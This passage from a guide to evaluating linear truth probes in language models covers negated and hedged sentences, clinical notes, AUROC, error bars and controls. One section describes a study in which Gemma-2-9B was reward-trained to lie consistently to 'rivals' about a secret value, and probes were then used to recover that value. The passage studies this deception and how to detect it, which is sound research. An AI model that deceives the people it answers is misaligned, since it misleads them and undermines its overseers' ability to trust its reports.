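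| Paris is possibly not in Spain. | no | yes | yes | partial |

If the speaker has a map, the labels for "true as worded" match the labels for "true without the hedge". The model knows these facts, so its confidence in the core claim should roughly follow the first column of labels, but the tester has to measure that confidence.

Of the 200 sentences that are true without the hedge, half contain "not", half contain "possibly" and half have a true core claim. This balance matters because Nguyen and colleagues found that middle-layer probes could distinguish negated from affirmative sentences with perfect accuracy. If more of the negated sentences were false, for example, a probe could score above chance just by detecting "not".

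Word order matters too. "Paris is possibly not in Spain" is a hedged claim, but "Paris cannot possibly be in Spain" is a firm denial. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* pairs its word list with a rule that ignores a hedge if a word like "not" or "never" is among the three words before it. A tester who generates sentences automatically can use a similar rule to find those with the wrong order. The list is also a source of more hedges, sorted into types such as verbs ("seem"), modals ("might") and adverbs ("perhaps").

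Hypothetical statements are best left out of these tests. Van de Sande and colleagues explain that knowing whether such a statement is true does not resolve its uncertainty, so it has no clear label.

### Short notes for testing absence

The city sentences can't test missing information because the model already knows the facts. For that, the tester can put a short clinical note before the claim:

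| Note contains | "The patient has a fever" | "The patient does not have a fever" |
|---|---|---|
| "Fever since Monday." | supported | contradicted |
| "No fever." | contradicted | supported |
| "Possible fever overnight." | undecided | undecided |
| nothing about fever | undecided | undecided |

Each finding should be tested with all four kinds of note, so that the probe can't predict the label from how common the finding is. Notes that don't mention the finding can include a sentence about something else to keep the length the same.

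To test whether the probe treats an unmentioned claim like a denied one, the tester can compare its readings of "The patient has a fever" after "No fever" and after notes that don't mention fever. The AUROC is the chance that a random reading taken after notes that don't mention fever is higher than one taken after "No fever". A value near 0.5 means that the probe doesn't distinguish between the two cases.

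### What to measure

The tester should fix the probe's weights, sign and cut-off before looking at any negated or hedged sentences. Four measurements then cover most failures.

**AUROC for each combination of polarity and hedge.** Each of the four combinations contains 50 sentences that are true without the hedge and 50 that are false. *Social Priors* also reports separate values for affirmative and negated statements. An AUROC of 0.05 should be reported as 0.05, because changing it to 0.95 would hide that the probe usually scored false sentences higher than true ones.

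**Whether a statement and its negation add up to 1.** Separate AUROCs don't show whether all the negated sentences score too high or too low. To check this, the tester can add each statement's reading $p(s)$ to that of its negation and take the average distance from 1:

$$D = \text{average of } \big|\,p(s) + p(\text{not } s) - 1\,\big|$$

Averaging the sums themselves would not work. Suppose a probe ignores "not" and gives 0.95 to both versions of every true core claim and 0.05 to both versions of every false one. The sums are 1.9 and 0.1, which average 1 even though $D$ is 0.9. Like the consistency loss in contrast-consistent search, $D$ can be zero for a useless or reversed probe, so it is informative only together with the AUROCs.

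**The shift caused by a hedge.** Let $z = w \cdot h + b$ be the probe's total before the sigmoid, which would compress differences near 0 and 1. The shift for one statement is

$$\Delta = z(\text{hedged}) - z(\text{plain})$$

The tester should average the shift caused by the hedge separately for true and false statements of each polarity. If the unhedged totals are 3 and −3 and the hedge halves both, the shifts are −1.5 and +1.5. If the hedge lowers both by 1, both shifts are −1. Any extra word might move the activation, so the tester should also measure the shift from adding a neutral word, as in "Paris is geographically in France".

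**Intervals that treat related sentences as a group.** The 400 sentences are not 400 independent pieces of evidence. A group such as Paris and Madrid supplies 16 of them, and they may all succeed or fail for the same reason. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives a standard error for an average score that allows for this. For accuracy in groups of equal size, it is approximately

$$SE = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_c (T_c - m a)^2}$$

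Here $n$ is the number of sentences, $m$ is the number in each group, $T_c$ is the number the probe gets right in group $c$, and $a$ is the overall accuracy. The result is larger when the probe tends to get sentences in the same group right or wrong together. With an accuracy of 80% on 400 sentences, the ordinary standard error is 2 percentage points. If the probe always got all 16 sentences in a group right or all 16 wrong, there would be only 25 independent results, and the standard error would be 8 points.

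A bootstrap is easier for the AUROC. The tester draws 25 groups at random, allowing repeats, keeps all 16 sentences from each, and recalculates the AUROC. After 1,000 to 2,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. Laubrock resampled pairs of statements in this way, and *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing language models, can resample whole groups.

Twenty-five groups is a small number. Stinard resampled 43 patients and warned that this was at the low end of what the method can handle. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against the usual formulas for fewer than a few hundred data points. A set of 100 core claims can reveal a complete reversal, but it can't show which of two fairly good probes is better. Telling them apart would require adding more cities, since more sentences about the same cities wouldn't be enough.

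### How a pooled score hides failure

Suppose 90% of the test sentences are affirmative and a probe gets 95% of them right. The other 10% are negated, and it gets 37% of those right, about as many as Levinstein and Herrmann's probes did on negated facts. The total is

$$0.9 \times 95\% + 0.1 \times 37\% = 89.2\%$$

The probe looks good overall, but its accuracy on negated sentences is below chance. The mix of affirmative and negated sentences is realistic, since Tan and Blanco cite an estimate that about 9% of the sentences in Wikipedia contain a negation. Overall accuracy can also stay the same while the probe gets worse. It would still be 89.2% if retraining raised accuracy on affirmative sentences by one point and lowered it on negated ones by nine.

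Tests of models' answers have shown the same thing. *ScoNe* (She, Bowman and colleagues, 2023) tested whether models can tell if one sentence follows from another. Each problem has six versions with up to two negations, and the negations change the right answer in only two of them. A program that ignores every "not" would get about two thirds of the problems right, but none of those where negation matters. With its best prompt, OpenAI's InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, scored 82% overall. It got at least 97% right in the three versions where no negation affected the inference, but 69% and less than 50% in the two where the answer changed.

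### Aliasing between truth and the required answer

If two labels agree on every training example, training can't determine which one the probe learns. *The Truth Was Never Gone* calls this perfect aliasing and demonstrates it with a game. The system prompt gives a model a secret value, 0 or 1. The model should report the value to an ally and the opposite to a rival.

| User | Secret value | Required answer |
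|---|---|---|
| ally | 0 | 0 |
| ally | 1 | 1 |
| rival | 0 | 1 |
| rival | 1 | 0 |

With allies, the truth and the required answer are the same. A researcher who trains one probe for each on these trials gets the same probe twice. With rivals, the labels are opposites, so the probe's two scores on rival trials must add up to 1:

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{required answer}} = 1 - \text{AUROC}_{\text{truth}}$$

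The study trained Gemma-2-9B with rewards until it lied to rivals every time. A probe trained on ally trials then had an AUROC for truth of 0.006 on rival trials. Someone who thought of it as a truth probe might conclude that the model had learned to hide the truth or no longer represented it. But a probe trained on both kinds of trial recovered the secret value perfectly from the same activations. (It also had about twice as many training examples, which may explain part of the difference.)

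Aliasing makes a reversal possible but doesn't guarantee one. In two models that gave rivals the same answer regardless of the secret value, the ally-trained probes scored 0.815 and 0.969.

The study points out the parallel with polarity. Allies correspond to affirmative sentences, rivals to negated ones, and the required answer to the truth of the core claim. A statement's truth depends on the combination of its polarity and the truth of its core claim, and no linear probe can compute that combination from the two properties separately. The tester should therefore train a second probe on all eight kinds of sentence and test it on cities it hasn't seen. If the second probe succeeds, the activations must already contain the combination.

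Asking the model "True or false?" creates the same problem, because "True" is then the required answer to every true statement. In the game, the model had to reply with letters whose meaning changed from trial to trial, such as "L" for 0 and "K" for 1. A tester can assign changing letters to "true" and "false" in the same way, to separate truth from the word or letter the model is about to produce. To separate truth from the required answer as well, the tester also has to ask for the wrong answer in some prompts.

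The study also found that training a new probe for each condition can be misleading. In Llama-3.1-8B, probes trained separately for each of 14 system prompts had AUROCs between 0.080 and 1.000 on rival trials, but a single probe trained with another prompt scored between 0.875 and 1.000 across all 14 prompts. On one prompt, the separately trained probe scored 0.080 and the single probe scored 0.986, although both were perfect on ally trials.

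But a fixed probe isn't always better. When the model had to work out the secret value from a comparison, a fixed probe fell to 0.282, while a retrained one reached 1.000. Comparisons of models or prompts should therefore report results from both kinds of probe.

In the main game, the prompt contained the secret value, so the successful probes may only have detected a copy of it. To guard against this, some of the clinical notes should imply a finding without stating it, for example by giving "temperature 36.8 °C" instead of "no fever".

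### Controls on the probe

**A text-only classifier** shows how well the wording alone predicts the label. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) trained four such classifiers on the same splits as its probes and used the best one as the baseline. One classifier used single words, one used single words plus adjacent pairs, one used sequences of three to five characters, and one used the length of the text. According to *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, a probe is evidence of information inside the model only if it beats both a text classifier and always choosing the most common label.

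A probe's score is hard to interpret without a simple baseline. In Laubrock's work on AI-written text, probes separated human from AI chat messages with a median d′ of 1.35, but a classifier that used only word frequencies reached 1.73.

The text-only classifier should score about 0.5 on the balanced city sentences, provided that each group of 16 sentences goes entirely into either the training set or the test set. If only "Paris is in France" were held out, for example, the plain training sentences would contain "France" only in the false claim about Madrid, so a word-based classifier would tend to get the held-out sentence wrong.

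**Random labels** show whether a probe can succeed by memorising. Hewitt and Liang introduced this control in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), giving each word a random label that stays the same wherever the word occurs. Here, the tester would give each city a random label and keep it for all of that city's sentences. If a probe predicts these labels on the test sentences, it has memorised cities that also appear in the training data. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes the resulting score, called selectivity:

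$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real labels} - \text{accuracy on the random labels}$$

A probe should be tested at every layer because it can be reversed in early layers and correct in later ones. But picking the best layer afterwards inflates the score. Vicidomini measured by how much by shuffling the labels and selecting the best layer again each time. The shuffled labels gave an average AUROC of 0.588, and 5% of the shuffles scored above 0.664. A score of 0.6 at the best layer in that experiment could easily have arisen by chance. *Why2Speak* (2026) avoids the problem by choosing the layer using only the training data.

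### Controls on the sentences

| Control | Example | Correct label | What success rules out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaningless marker | "Paris is ttt in Spain." | none | a reaction to any extra or odd word |
| New negation word | "Paris isn't in Spain." | true | a reaction only to the word "not" |
| New type of negation | "It is untrue that Paris is in Spain." | true | a rule that covers only one form of negation |
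| Double negation | "It is not the case that Paris is not in France." | true | a reversal whenever a negation is present |
| Negation outside the claim | "Paris, which is not a village, is in France." | true | a reaction to "not" anywhere in the sentence |
| "Not only" | "Paris is not only in France but also on the Seine." | true | a reaction to "not" next to the claim, whatever its scope |

Each control needs equal numbers of true and false versions. For example, "Paris is not only in Spain but also on the Seine" is a false version.

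The marker should change the readings much less than "not" does. Sadiekh and colleagues repeated their experiment with other meaningless strings in place of "ttt" and found that their metrics behaved more consistently in larger models. It is therefore worth trying several strings with a small model.

The controls with new negation words apply to probes already trained on some negated sentences. Tan and Blanco's collection has 214 cues, of which 167 are affixal, such as "unable", 36 are single words and 11 are longer phrases, such as "no longer". A tester could first hold out a few cues of each type from training, then hold out one whole type. If the probe passes the first test but fails the second, it has learned a form of negation that doesn't carry over to other forms.

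Double negation needs its own control because training a model on single negation can make it worse at double negation. She et al. tested DeBERTa, a small Microsoft model, after training it on general inference problems. It answered 5% of examples correctly when exactly one negation affected the answer and 91% when two cancelled out. Further training on a dataset in which about half the examples contained a single negation raised single-negation accuracy to 100% but cut double-negation accuracy to 8.9%. The model had learned that a negation reverses the answer, but not that a second one reverses it back. Adding examples of all six versions to the training data brought every score to 100%.

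*A Comprehensive Taxonomy of Negation for NLP and Neural Retrievers* (2025) points out that two negations don't always cancel. For example, someone who is "not unhappy" isn't necessarily happy. Putting "It is not the case that" before a sentence is safer because it negates the whole sentence.

### Methods from clinical evaluation

People can disagree about what a hedge means or whether a note implies a finding. At least two of them should therefore label the hedged sentences and the notes independently. Agreement between annotators is usually reported as kappa, which corrects for chance:

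$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

Kappa is $(P_o - P_e)/(1 - P_e)$, where $P_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $P_e$ is the rate expected by chance. If raters agree on 80% of the items and would agree on 66% by chance, kappa is 0.41. Stinard obtained a kappa of 0.413 from three physicians who judged answers to questions about patients. Stinard also audited the automatically generated reference answers and found that 56% were defective. If physicians can't agree on a label, a probe's failure to match it is only weak evidence against the probe.

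Stinard built the system, so the main result left out Stinard's own ratings. For the same reason, the person who writes the test sentences shouldn't be the only one to label them.

The tester should report results for the notes separately for each class (present, absent, possible and not mentioned), because high overall scores hid weak results on rare classes in the 2010 competition. The tester should also set the cut-off on one hospital's notes and keep it unchanged when testing the probe on another's. The same annotators should label both sets, because different definitions caused part of the drop in accuracy between hospitals. The tester should resample whole patients when calculating confidence intervals.

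### Matching results to causes

A failure is harder to interpret than a success because, as *Excess Separability* (2026) notes, it shows only that a linear probe can't detect the property at the chosen point in the model. In the table, "the probe" is the fixed probe under test, and "the second probe" is the one trained on all eight kinds of sentence.

| Result | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| AUROC near 1 on affirmative sentences and near 0 on negated ones; the second probe succeeds on both | The probe follows the core claim, or how closely its terms are associated. |
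| AUROC near 1 on affirmative sentences and near 0.5 on negated ones; the second probe succeeds on both | The probe's direction mixes the truth of the statement and of the core claim about equally. |
| Both probes fail on negated sentences at every layer | The model may not have combined the claim with "not", or the information may be at another token or in a non-linear form. |
| Both AUROCs near 1, but statements and their negations don't add up to 1 | "Not" shifts all readings up or down, so one cut-off doesn't suit both polarities. |
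| A text-only classifier does as well as the probe | The wording gives the labels away. |
| "ttt" changes the readings as much as "not" does | The probe reacts to an extra or unusual word. |
| Correct with "not", wrong with "untrue" | The probe depends on particular cues. |
| Correct with one negation, reversed with two | The reading changes with the presence of a negation, and the second one doesn't cancel the first. |
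| Reversed on "not only" | The probe reacts to the cue without regard to its scope. |
| Correct only when "true" always has the same answer letter | The probe reads the coming answer. |
| A hedge changes the readings no more than a neutral word does | The probe ignores the hedge. |
| A hedge lowers the readings of true and false affirmative statements equally | The hedge acts like a weak denial or simply moves the cut-off. |
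| A hedge moves true and false statements towards 0.5 | The probe follows the writer's commitment, or the hedge has made the truth of the claim harder to read. |
| The same readings after "No fever" and after a note that doesn't mention fever | The probe treats silence as a denial. |
| Good results on one hospital's notes and poor results on another's | The probe or its cut-off depends on one hospital's style, or the annotators used different definitions. |
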